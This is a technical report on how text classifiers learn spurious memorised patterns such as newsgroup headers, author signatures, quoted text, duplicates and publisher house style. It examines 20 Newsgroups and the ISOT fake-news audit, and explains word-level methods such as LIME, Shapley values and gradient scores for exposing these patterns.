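# Detecting spurious memorised patterns in text classifiers with concept-level explanations

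## How a text classifier comes to rely on the wrong words

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam. Developers usually train it on labelled texts rather than write its rules themselves. A learning algorithm adjusts the program until its output matches the labels as often as possible. The algorithm receives only the texts and their labels, not the reasons for the labels. The program can therefore come to rely on any feature that accompanies a label, even one unrelated to what the label means.

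A well-known case comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of roughly 20,000 messages from twenty internet discussion groups of the early 1990s. In April 2016 the blog post *LIME* described a classifier that separated posts in an atheist group from posts in a Christian one. It labelled 92.4% of unseen posts correctly, even though the two groups share much of their vocabulary. The LIME method scores the words behind a single prediction. On one correctly labelled atheist post it picked out "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP". All three come from a line in the message header, NNTP-Posting-Host, which identifies the machine that sent the message and has no bearing on religion. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, reported the same fault in a different kind of classifier with 94% accuracy on unseen posts.

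### From posts to numbers

The algorithm learns from labelled texts called the training data. Developers keep back another set of labelled texts, the held-out test set, and count how many the finished classifier gets right. In 20 Newsgroups, each message is labelled with the group where it appeared, not by a reader judging its content, so anything that identifies a message's origin also predicts its label.

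An algorithm needs numbers, and the oldest way to supply them is the bag of words, which gives every word in the collection a column and records a count or frequency score in it for each text. *Real world datasets*, a page in the documentation of the widely used Python machine learning library scikit-learn, gives an example in which 2,034 posts from four newsgroups yield 34,118 columns. An average post has nonzero values in 159 of them. The bag of words discards word order, so "Posting" in a header and "Posting" at the start of a sentence are counted in the same column. With about seventeen times as many columns as posts, the algorithm also has many ways to fit the labels.

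A linear classifier multiplies the value in each column by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means one label and a low total means the other. The classifier in the 2016 blog post was a random forest, which combined the results of 500 decision trees. Each tree put the text through a branching series of tests on the columns.

Neural classifiers don't have a column for each word. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) used a simple neural classifier in which DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, converts a text into 768 numbers, and a single linear layer weighs those numbers to produce a label. The numbers that a network computes internally while it processes a text are its activations. An activation need not correspond to any one word, so a developer cannot look up the weight for "Posting" as with a bag of words.

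### The arithmetic of "Posting"

According to the blog post, "Posting" appears in 21.6% of the training posts but only twice in the Christian class. Hugging Face's *20 Newsgroups* page lists 480 atheist and 599 Christian training posts, so the word appears in about 233 of the 1,079 posts, and about 231 of those are atheist.

| Training posts | Atheist | Christian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "Posting" | 231 | 2 | 233 |
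| Without "Posting" | 249 | 597 | 846 |
| All | 480 | 599 | 1,079 |

The word "Posting" appears in 231 of 480 atheist posts (48.1%) and 2 of 599 Christian posts (0.33%). The ratio of the two frequencies is about 144, and its natural logarithm is 4.97. A naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent, moves its score towards atheism by that logarithm when a post contains "Posting". The class sizes contribute log(480/599) = −0.22. The sum, 4.75, corresponds to a 99.1% probability that a post with the word is atheist, which equals the share in the table (231 of 233).

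Other algorithms reach the same place by reducing error. Most of them minimise some version of the average training loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the classifier's output for text i, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ is a penalty for the mismatch. Nothing in the formula separates a lasting relation from an accident of the collection. As Grunenwald and colleagues point out, a model that minimises this quantity over pooled data exploits every correlation in the pool.

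Consider how much there is to gain here. A classifier that always answers "Christian" makes 480 mistakes on the training posts. One that answers "atheist" whenever it finds "Posting", and "Christian" otherwise, makes 251, and it has used a single word. Logistic regression, a standard linear method, shows where the weight comes from. Start with a weight of zero and a predicted probability of one half for every post. Each of the 231 atheist posts containing the word pushes the weight up by 0.5, and each of the two Christian posts pulls it down by 0.5, for a net push of 114.5. The push dies away only when the predicted probability matches the observed 99.1%. If "Posting" were the only column, the final weight would be 5.62, the logarithm of the odds ratio. (The odds of the atheist label are 231/2 with the word and 249/597 without it, and the first figure is about 277 times the second.)

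The weight on "Posting" may well be smaller in a full classifier. "NNTP" and "Host" appear in the same header line, so a linear method can divide the weight among all three words, and many methods also penalise large weights. A decision tree has no weights, but it is likely to test for "Posting" early because that one test removes so many mistakes.

### What makes a pattern spurious

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) define artifacts in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. Let f(x) equal 1 if a text x has some feature and 0 if it does not. Let D be the distribution the training texts came from, and D* the distribution that represents the task the developers want done. The feature is an artifact if f(x) correlates with the label in D but not in D*. Artifacts are also called shortcuts or, as in the rest of this report, spurious patterns. In the newsgroup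 data, the probability of the atheist label is 44.5% overall and 99.1% for texts containing "Posting". There is no reason to expect any gap among atheist and Christian writings at large, most of which have no such header.

D* is an ideal, not an available dataset, so someone has to decide what the task is, and researchers disagree about which correlations to rule out. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a favourable review, because a competent reader would check the context for negation or sarcasm. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, responds with the example "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves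 the label unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is also easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, express a similar contrast as two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if someone replaced the feature in a text that has it. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a reader needs it but cannot decide the label from it alone. Header words, like the director's name, score low on both. Deleting the header from an atheist's post does not change the post's correct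 label.

That gives a workable line between an ordinary topical cue and the patterns at issue here. A word such as "resurrection" can mislead, since atheists discuss the resurrection too, but it is part of what the post is about. A memorised pattern is a spurious pattern that consists of a recurring piece of text, and it predicts the label because of where the text came from. There are four main kinds:

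- A fixed header or template. The frequency of the NNTP-Posting-Host line differs from group to group, and scikit-learn names the "Distribution" line as another clue of the same sort.
- An author's signature. scikit-learn's *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, the note to a change in the library's code, explains the chain: the signature identifies the person, and the person identifies the group. Removing headers does not cure this. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the classifier then picked up the names of prolific posters.
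- A recurring quotation. People replying to a message quote it, so large amounts of one post turn up inside others from the same group. Even the stock phrase that introduces a quotation, "In article … wrote", makes "article" an informative word.
- A duplicated document. If several copies of one text carry the same label, every phrase in it becomes evidence for that label, and a copy in the test set rewards plain recognition. Duplicates can also carry conflicting labels. Hugging Face lists one version of 20 Newsgroups with 1,000 atheist posts and another, which leaves out messages sent to several groups at once, with 799.

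Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three ways such patterns get into a collection. The label may cause the feature, as when an office puts a standard heading on every complaint it files. A common cause may produce both, as with a signature, since the same person chooses the group and signs the message. Or the collectors may have kept texts selectively, so that a feature and a label appear together more often in the sample than outside it.

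### In the data, or in the classifier?

The table above describes only the posts. Its word counts make it likely that a classifier will rely on "Posting", but they cannot show that a particular classifier does. Two classifiers trained on the same data can differ in whether they use the word.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives the clearest recent evidence that a pattern can correlate with a label without the classifier relying on it. The study used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A statistical search found ten surface patterns, each correlated with one of these labels. The researchers then had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine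 of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative from 2019, relied on six, and was unaffected by three patterns linked to contradiction that BERT did use. The strength of the correlation was a poor guide to whether a model relied on a pattern. Neither model relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it had an odds ratio of 10.01. The study tested short patterns of wording and structure, not signatures or headers, so it doesn't show how often classifiers ignore memorised text.

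A classifier's reliance on the wrong words can also be partial. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on film reviews from the website IMDB, some of which include a score such as "8/10". They then altered the score in 100 test reviews that contained one. Deleting the score changed the predicted label in 9% of the reviews. Subtracting it from ten, so that a 1 became a 9, changed the label in 34%, and putting a 1 in every favourable review and a 10 in every unfavourable one changed it in 38%. The classifier clearly used the scores, but it also used other parts of the text, since most predictions stayed the same under each edit.

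### Why the test set misses the fault

Accuracy on held-out texts, the usual check on a classifier, is close to useless for detecting this fault. The test set for 20 Newsgroups consists of later messages from the same groups, with the same headers and many of the same people. "Posting" appears in almost 20% of the 717 atheist and Christian test posts, again only twice in the Christian class. The one-word rule described earlier is right on 77% of the training posts and would be right on about 74% of the test posts, so anyone looking only at those figures would conclude that it generalises. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set with the same defect, in which the patient's identification number predicted the diagnosis in both the training and validation data.

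Collecting more texts does not remove a false correlation if the collection procedure is biased. Gardner and colleagues model such a procedure with two equally likely labels and a word that carries no information about the label. Whenever the collector finds the word in a text with the "wrong" label, the collector discards the text with probability r and draws another. Among the remaining texts that contain the word, the probability of the favoured label is 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.5 that is two thirds, regardless of sample size. A larger sample only makes the estimate of the false correlation more precise, and a test set collected the same way contains the same correlation.

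A developer who chooses the classifier with the higher test score can end up with the one that does worse when a shortcut changes. Grunenwald and colleagues built shortcuts into three text collections by three different mechanisms. They trained the same DistilBERT classifier twice on each of the nine combinations, once in the ordinary way and once with a penalty on features whose relation to the label varied between two parts of the training data. Ordinary training scored higher in all nine comparisons on held-out texts from the same mixture, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but lower in all nine on texts where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A complete reversal is harsher than most changes a classifier will meet in use, where a header is more likely to disappear than to point to the wrong label.

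An explanation of a classifier therefore has to establish both which text mattered to the prediction and whether it should have, since accuracy shows neither. Experiments can show which text mattered, but judging whether it should have requires someone who knows the task. Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness depends on such knowledge. For example, "8/10" in an IMDB review is excellent evidence that the reviewer liked the film, and relying on it is a fault only if the classifier was supposed to learn how people express opinions in prose.

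## Audits of text collections with recurring boilerplate

The most direct check on a suspected pattern is to remove it from the texts and measure the score again. This needs no explanation method, only a rule for finding the pattern and, often, retraining. The result depends heavily on the rule. The standard rules for 20 Newsgroups are rough and miss the signature of one of the most frequent posters.

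### Stripping the newsgroup posts

A worked example in scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, from version 0.18 of the documentation, uses a naive Bayes classifier to sort posts into four groups: atheism, computer graphics, space and miscellaneous religion. The measure of success is the F-score, 2PR/(P + R), averaged over the four groups. Precision, P, is the fraction of the classifier's picks for a group that belong there, and recall, R, is the fraction of the group's posts that the classifier finds. "Stripped" posts are those without headers, signatures and quoted text.

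| Training posts | Test posts | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 0.882 |
| Complete | Stripped | 0.773 |
| Stripped | Stripped | 0.770 |

Stripping only the test posts lowers the score by 10.9 points. The classifier is the same in both cases, so it must have relied on something in the removed text. Stripping the training posts as well lowers the score by another 0.3 points, or about four of the 1,353 test posts, which is too little to interpret.

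The retrained classifier does no better, which is a little surprising because it learned from posts like the ones in its test. This is probably because naive Bayes sets each word's weight from that word's own counts, so "moon" gets much the same weight whether or not the training posts have headers. Retraining may matter more with logistic regression, because it sets all its weights together and a strong header word can reduce the weight on words about the subject.

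The 10.9-point fall is only a rough measure of spurious evidence, because the filters also remove some good evidence. A newsgroup header includes the subject line, and one post from the atheist group has the subject "Morality? (was Re: <Political Atheists?)", which anyone sorting the posts by hand would use. Quoted text is often about the topic too. Any boilerplate that the filters miss still raises the two lower scores.

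### What the filters miss

The filters are short pieces of code. In scikit-learn's *_twenty_newsgroups.py*, as of version 1.7.2, they work as follows:

- The header filter deletes everything before the first blank line.
- The quotation filter deletes any line that begins with ">" or "|", begins with "In article" or "Quoted from", or contains a phrase such as "writes:" or "said:".
- The signature filter starts at the bottom of the post and moves up until it reaches a line that is blank or consists only of hyphens. It deletes that line and everything below it.

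Newsgroup headers follow a standard format, so the header filter is reliable. A note in the code warns that the other two filters are "not always correct", and examples are easy to find. A stripped copy of the posts on Hugging Face includes a reply about a sedative in which every quoted line begins with "A(>". The quotation filter looks for ">" at the start of the line, so the whole quotation remains, along with its author's e-mail address. A quotation also remains in a reply from a motorcycling group, where the writer marks quoted lines with colons and introduces them with "wibbled:" where most people would put "wrote:".

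More seriously, the signature filter can leave an entire signature in place. Gordon Banks, a regular contributor to the medical group sci.med, signed his posts with his name, his e-mail address and a quotation that begins "Skepticism is the chastity of the intellect". In the stripped copy, the full signature remains at the end of a post about headache drugs, beneath a line of hyphens. If scikit-learn's filter produced the copy, the probable cause is a second line of hyphens below the quotation. The filter works up from the bottom, so it would have reached that line first, deleted it and stopped, leaving the signature intact.

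The same filter can also delete too much. Many posts have no signature, and in those the last blank line usually comes just before the final paragraph, so the filter removes that paragraph. Stripped versions of 20 Newsgroups therefore keep some boilerplate and lose some content. These errors also appear in redistributed copies, including one on Hugging Face that was reportedly made with the recommended stripping.

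### Signatures found without any labels

In *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) came across the surviving signatures while testing a method called CorEx. CorEx uses no labels. It looks for groups of words that occur together and summarises each group with a hidden variable, which is either on or off in these experiments.

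CorEx starts from a quantity called total correlation,

TC(X) = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X),

where each Xᵢ records whether word i appears in a post and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The sum treats the words separately, and H(X) treats them jointly. The two are equal when the words are independent, so TC is then zero. CorEx searches for a hidden variable Y that makes TC(X) − TC(X|Y) as large as possible. In other words, once Y is known, the words in the group should carry little further information about one another.

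This search is very well suited to finding signatures. The words "skepticism", "chastity" and "shameful" all appear whenever Banks signs a post, but they rarely appear together elsewhere. A variable that is on for his posts and off for the rest accounts for nearly all of the correlation among these words.

Ver Steeg and Galstyan pooled the training and test sets, a total of 18,846 posts, and stripped them with the scikit-learn filters. CorEx produced 326 variables at its lowest level from the ten thousand most frequent words. Three of them perfectly matched the posts of individual authors: Banks, D. Medin and B. Beauchaine. These variables did not match other people's posts that only mentioned the names. All three men had elaborate signatures with long quotations. Another variable matched every post containing an image. Users then sent pictures by encoding them as text, which produces odd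 short strings that appear together and almost nowhere else. All four variables ranked among the top twenty by the strength of the correlation they explained.

The strongest regularities in the "cleaned" posts included signatures and fragments of encoded files. CorEx was not designed to measure how much these would help a classifier. A signature predicts the newsgroup only to the extent that its owner keeps to one group, and an encoded picture does so only to the extent that some groups exchange more pictures than others.

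### Words that go with a label

A ranked list for each label quickly shows which words the classifier associates with it. The scikit-learn example prints ten words per group for the classifier trained on complete posts. The atheist list includes "livesey", "keith", "caltech" and "sgi" alongside "god" and "atheists". The space list has "henry" and "toronto" next to "moon" and "nasa", and the religion list has "sandvik" and "kent". According to the documentation, some of these words match the names and addresses of people who posted at the time.

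The ranking in that example is crude. It orders words by their probability within a group, so a word that is common everywhere ranks high everywhere, and "edu" and "com" appear in all four lists. A better ranking also takes account of how far a word favours one label. One such measure is local mutual information, which Bao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Text Classification with Distributional Signatures*, used to find characteristic words in news headlines. For a word w and a label l it is

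p(w, l) · ln[p(l | w) / p(l)].

The first factor is the fraction of all texts that contain the word and have the label. The second is large when the label is much more common among texts containing the word than among all texts. Boilerplate tends to score high on both because it is frequent and appears under one label.

A later example, scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, ranks each word by its classifier weight multiplied by its average value in the training posts. It uses the same four groups and a linear method called ridge classification. The top five words for atheism are "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech".

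The documentation includes a post that shows how a university became associated with atheism. Jon Livesey, writing from the computer company SGI, replies to Keith Schneider, and the line introducing the quotation contains Schneider's Caltech address. Schneider's name and university therefore appear in other people's posts when they argue with him. A filter that removed only each sender's own details would leave this clue in place.

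After stripping, the top five words for atheism are "don", "people", "say", "religion" and "post". The names have gone from the top of the list, and the classifier's vocabulary has shrunk from 7,831 words to 5,316. This is encouraging, but a list of five words is a poor test for leftover boilerplate. A signature like Banks's appears in a small share of posts, so its words can strongly affect how those posts are classified and still rank low on average. Eight kinds of classifier trained on the stripped posts reach accuracies between 70.0% and 77.9%, but these figures don't measure how much of that accuracy comes from the signatures that remain.

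### A fake-news collection with one real publisher

In 20 Newsgroups, boilerplate interferes with a real task. The ISOT collection of real and fake news poses a harder problem because its labels coincide with its sources. All 21,417 real articles come from Reuters, while the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on ISOT, which should raise suspicion because judging whether a claim is true generally takes evidence from outside the text.

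In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited the collection with deliberately simple tools: word and word-pair frequencies and four linear classifiers. The F-scores in this audit are for the "fake" label.

The first test used only the articles' metadata. Real and fake articles share no values in the subject field. Real articles have "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have one of six other values, such as "left-news" or "Middle-east". A classifier that received only this field scored 1.000. The dates are also suspicious, because 2,926 fake articles fall outside the period that the real ones cover. Training a metadata-only baseline like this takes minutes. If it scores perfectly, the results of any classifier that also uses the field can't be interpreted.

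Many studies leave the subject field out, so Verma then looked for leaks in the titles and bodies. Reuters articles usually open with a dateline, the name of a city followed by "(Reuters)". The agency's name appears in 99.21% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones. Its score for the real label is about 0.35, using the local mutual information measure above. A word that appeared in 100 real articles and no fake ones would score less than 0.002.

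Duplicate articles were the other source of leakage. After an ordinary random split, 1,739 of 8,978 test articles (19.37%) appeared word for word in the training set. Almost all the duplicated bodies were from fake articles (6,026, compared with 225 from real ones). The count includes only exact copies, so including lightly edited versions would raise it.

Verma then removed each leak and trained a logistic regression classifier again.

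| Version of the titles and bodies | F-score |
|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.9935 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Agency name and dateline removed | 0.9886 |
| Both removed | 0.9814 |

Verma infers from the duplicates that about a fifth of the original test score came from retrieving memorised strings. That seems too strong. If the classifier had needed its memory of those articles to label them correctly, removing them should have lowered the score by far more than 0.70 points. It would probably have labelled most of them correctly without having memorised them. Deduplication is still necessary, but it barely changes the score here.

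### House style

A score of 0.9814 is still implausibly good for a program with no access to facts. To find the rest of the signal, Verma deleted the single words with the largest weights and every word pair containing them. Without the top 100 words the F-score was 0.9600, and without the top 1,000 it was 0.9263. The deleted words included "said", "video", "image", "featured", "getty" and the names of weekdays.

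These words reflect publishers' habits. "Said" and the weekdays are typical of agency reports, which attribute statements and date events. "Featured image" and "Getty Images" are credits that websites attach to pictures. A few are fixed phrases and count as memorised patterns in the sense used here. Others are stylistic, spread over thousands of words, and no filter for recurring passages would catch them. Verma concludes that filtering individual words cannot clean this collection, and the deletion results support that.

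Two further tests are consistent with this but provide weaker evidence. Using titles alone gave an F-score of 0.9265, and training on just 543 articles, 2% of the training set, gave 0.9334. Verma treats a high score from so few texts as a warning sign and recommends this small-sample test as a routine check. A high score shows that the signal is easy to learn, but many legitimate tasks are easy too. For example, a few hundred articles might be enough to teach a classifier to separate sport from cookery.

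### New topics, later dates

A better test changes the relation between the pattern and the label. Verma did this by splitting the cleaned collection by subject. The training set contained Reuters articles on US politics and fake articles from three subject categories, and the test set contained Reuters world news and fake articles from the other three. A separate split put the earliest articles in the training set and the latest in the test set. The audit compared the best linear classifier with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on the same articles.

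Interpreting the results requires average precision as well as the F-score. Average precision depends only on how well a classifier ranks articles from most to least likely to be fake, not on the cutoff for labelling an article fake. It equals 1 if every fake article ranks above every real one.

| Test articles | Linear: F-score | Linear: average precision | DistilBERT: F-score | DistilBERT: average precision |
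|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.9905 | 0.9995 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| Later dates | 0.9774 | 0.9964 | 0.9922 | 0.9999 |
| New subjects | 0.8067 | 0.9475 | 0.2592 | 0.8711 |

Splitting the data by date barely reduced performance. Publishers did not change their style much over the period, so later articles contained the same clues. Testing on newer texts is a common way to make an evaluation more realistic, but here it would not have revealed the problem.

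The fall on new subjects looks dramatic, but part of it is arithmetic. Fake articles make up 46.1% of the random test set and only 11.9% of the new-subject one. Precision depends on that share. If π is the share of fake articles, R the recall and e the fraction of real articles that the classifier wrongly labels fake, then

P = πR / [πR + (1 − π)e].

For the linear classifier on new subjects, R is 0.950 and e is about 5.5%. With π = 0.119 this gives a precision of 0.70. With π = 0.461 the same error rates would give 0.94. Verma corrected for the difference by drawing test samples with the original share of fake articles, and the F-score rose from 0.8067 to 0.9427. The classifier still did worse on new subjects than on the random split, where it mislabelled 24 of 4,186 real articles. Its error rate on real articles rose almost tenfold, from 0.6% to about 5.5%.

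DistilBERT did much worse. Its precision of 0.1489 and recall of 0.9992 imply that it labelled about 77% of the Reuters world news fake. Even after the correction for class shares, its F-score was only 0.6886. Repeating the training from five random starting points gave similar results, with an average uncorrected F-score of 0.2575. Testing on held-out articles from the training subjects did not reveal the problem, since the score there was 0.9995, slightly higher than in the random split.

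Verma argues that the larger model used its extra capacity to learn the shortcut. The collection contains no publisher with both real and fake articles, so nothing in it can separate a rule about truth from a rule about source, and training favours whichever is easier to learn. This reasoning about the data is sound, but the conclusion about capacity is less secure because it rests on one model and the two classifiers received slightly different text. The linear one received only letters and apostrophes, while DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits. Verma considers this an advantage for DistilBERT that cannot explain its poor transfer. But punctuation and number formats are also part of house style, so the extra information could have improved DistilBERT's score on familiar articles and made the fall on unfamiliar ones steeper.

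The split changes several things at once, a flaw that Verma partly acknowledges. The real articles in the training set were all Reuters reports on US politics, so a classifier that fails on Reuters world news may have learned the topic rather than the style. Every real article in the test set also came from Reuters, so the agency's style remained a valid clue. That may be why the linear classifier ranked the new articles as well as it did. A source-disjoint split, in which no publisher appears in both the training and the test set, would be cleaner. Verma recommends this for future work, but it is not possible with ISOT because all its real articles come from Reuters.

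### A collection from elsewhere

The remaining option was to test on different data, so Verma trained the classifiers on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles and applied them to LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. LIAR's 1,267 test statements have six grades of truthfulness, which Verma reduced to true and false. Given one false and one true statement, logistic regression ranked the false one as more likely to be false 54% of the time, the best linear classifier 56% and DistilBERT 57%, compared with 50% for a random ranking. All of them were less accurate at labelling individual statements than a rule that labels every statement true, which is right 56.35% of the time.

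This is strong evidence that a score of 0.99 on ISOT does not show that a classifier can judge truth, but weaker evidence that the classifier relies on boilerplate. LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles 415, so the test changes the length and type of text as well as the source. It is also doubtful that anyone could do well on LIAR from the wording alone. A classifier that had learned nothing from datelines or picture credits might fail just as badly. Verma suggests repeating the test with full articles from another collection, which would at least remove the difference in length.

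### Why a small drop can hide heavy reliance

In the ISOT cleaning table, removing the agency name and retraining lowered the score by 0.49 points, which shows that other patterns could almost fully replace the name. The drop doesn't measure how much the original classifier relied on it, because the second score comes from a different classifier, trained on the cleaned text. The original might have used "Reuters" to identify almost every real article, and the retrained classifier could have used "said" and the weekdays nearly as well. Such replaceable patterns are common when one publisher supplies a whole class.

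Keeping the classifier fixed and changing only the test texts avoids this problem. In the newsgroup example, this lowered the score from 0.882 to 0.773, which is direct evidence that one naive Bayes classifier relied on the headers (including the subject line), signatures and quotations taken together. It doesn't show how much of the fall came from "livesey", "caltech" or a useful word in the subject line.

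The linear classifiers' weights partly show how individual words affect predictions. DistilBERT has no comparable word weights, and the audit cannot show whether the model failed on Reuters world news because of the punctuation, the unfamiliar countries or the absence of Washington politics.

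## Word-level explanations and the patterns they exposed

A word-level explanation scores each word in a text by how much it affected one prediction. The audits described above needed a suspected pattern and a rule for deleting it, but a developer can produce a word-level explanation for any text without either. The best-known method is LIME, which picked out "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP" in the atheist's post.

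### How LIME scores words

LIME uses only the classifier's output, not its weights or activations, so it works on any text classifier. It explains a prediction in five steps:

1. Make several thousand copies of the text and delete a random selection of words from each. The number of deleted words is random too. "I hate this movie" becomes "I hate movie", "I movie", "I hate" and so on.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the label.
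3. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original text.
4. Choose a small number of words, K, whose presence or absence best predicts the recorded probabilities.
5. Fit a linear formula to those K words. The coefficients are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues write this as a search for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g).

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for the copy z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words the copy kept. Ω(g) is infinite if the formula uses more than K words and zero otherwise. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the cosine distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. For a text of 100 different words and σ = 0.25, a copy that keeps 81 words is at distance 0.1 and has weight 0.85, while a copy that keeps 25 is at distance 0.5 and has weight 0.02. The scores therefore describe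 how the classifier behaves near this one text, and the same word may score differently in another.

LIME works as intended in simple cases. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that if a classifier only checks whether one particular word is present, LIME gives that word a score of one and every other word a score of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on book and DVD reviews, using classifiers limited to at most ten words per review so they knew which words the explanation should identify. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words these classifiers used.

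LIME generates its copies of a text randomly, so two runs on the same text can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) refers to documented instability across repeated runs. Running LIME again before acting on a suspicious word takes little effort.

ELI5's *TextExplainer*, a tutorial for a Python library that inspects classifiers, demonstrates two other quick checks. Its example is a newsgroup post about kidney stones, which a classifier assigned to the medical group with a probability of 0.995. The first check is to delete words that LIME highlighted. Deleting six of them, including "kidney", "medication" and "pain", lowered the probability to 0.376, so the words did matter. The second check is to see how well the linear formula reproduces the classifier's labels on fresh copies of the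 text. Here the two agreed 98.6% of the time, with closer copies weighted more heavily.

Poor agreement is a useful warning, but good agreement does not show that an explanation is right. ELI5 built an artificial classifier that chose the medical group if a text had an odd number of characters or contained "medication". LIME found the word but could not represent the length, and agreement fell to 79%. Another classifier used fragments of four or five characters instead of whole words, yet LIME reached 92% agreement with a plausible but wrong explanation of how the classifier worked. LIME tested the classifier only on texts with whole words deleted, which could not reveal that it used fragments.

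### Headers first, then names

In the blog post *LIME*, a random forest that classified 92.4% of unseen posts correctly gave the atheist's post a 0.57 probability of being atheist. Two words from the post's header, "Host" and "NNTP", scored 0.14 and 0.12. If the scores are right, deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.31, and *LIME* reports a result close to that. The classifier would therefore have mislabelled the post without those two words. The deletion is better evidence than the scores because it tests the classifier directly.

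Ribeiro and colleagues' other classifier was a support vector machine that labelled a post by its similarity to selected training posts. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, and its explanation of one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The last probably comes from the "Re:" that opens the subject line of a reply. To estimate how the classifier would do elsewhere, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. The classifier labelled 57.3% of these pages correctly, against 50% for guessing. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many ways, so the headers may not explain the whole drop, but the explanation had given a reason to expect one.

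Ribeiro and colleagues give no accuracy for the version without headers, which relied on the names of prolific posters instead. A second tutorial, ELI5's *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, shows a similar reliance on names in linear classifiers, whose weights can be read without LIME. Its classifiers sorted posts about atheism, Christianity, computer graphics and medicine. Logistic regression trained on complete posts gave "mathew" (1.99) and "keith" (1.93) more weight for atheism than the word "atheism" (1.83).

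The word-level explanation split a single header line into three moderately important words, "host", "nntp" and "posting", with weights of −1.24, −1.18 and −0.89 against the Christian group. Together they lowered that group's score by 3.3, which divided the odds by about 28.

ELI5 then removed headers and signatures but left quotations in place. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.2%, and the tutorial presents the lower figure as a fairer measure. A later linear classifier trained on these posts still gave large weights to "keith", "livesey" and "mathew". The second-strongest word for atheism was "writes", which introduces quotations. The pair "rutgers edu" was strong evidence for the Christianity class, and in one post it came from a quoted message identifier ending in "athos.rutgers.edu". Anyone who removes a pattern therefore has to explain the retrained classifier too.

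### Sharing the credit among words

"NNTP" and "Host" occur in the same header line, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a post contains either word and 0 if it contains neither. If a post contains both, deleting just one doesn't change the output. A method that deletes one word at a time would therefore score both at zero, even though the label depends entirely on them. Ribeiro and colleagues met this problem when they compared LIME with a procedure that removes words one by one. The procedure did substantially worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect.

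Shapley values deal with this by considering every combination of words. They come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. If v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in the set S are present, and the text has d words, the Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over all sets S that leave out word i. The second bracket is the change in output when the word joins the set. The first is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order. The Shapley value therefore answers the question: if the words arrived in random order, how much would this one change the output on average? In the example, whichever of the two words arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1/2. The scores for all words always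 add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for a text with no words.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires 2ᵈ model outputs, over a million for a text of 20 words, so practical versions use a sample of the combinations of words. KernelSHAP, for example, fits a linear formula to incomplete copies of the text, as LIME does, but weights the copies so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values.

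Someone also has to decide how the program removes a word. It might delete the word, replace it with a neutral symbol or average over plausible replacements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation. Half-deleted texts are unlike the training data, and a classifier can respond to them erratically.

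Gradient scores avoid deletion altogether. A neural classifier represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and the gradient

∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

measures how fast the output would change if those numbers changed very slightly. Since a word has many numbers, a common score is the length of its gradient vector. This drops the sign, so a high score doesn't indicate which label the word favoured. A variant, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by xᵢ to estimate the word's contribution and not just the classifier's sensitivity to it. Either version is cheap, needing about one backward pass through the network, but both can miss an important word if the output has levelled off. In the two-word example, treating presence as a number between 0 and 1, the output is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Its gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is zero when both words are present.

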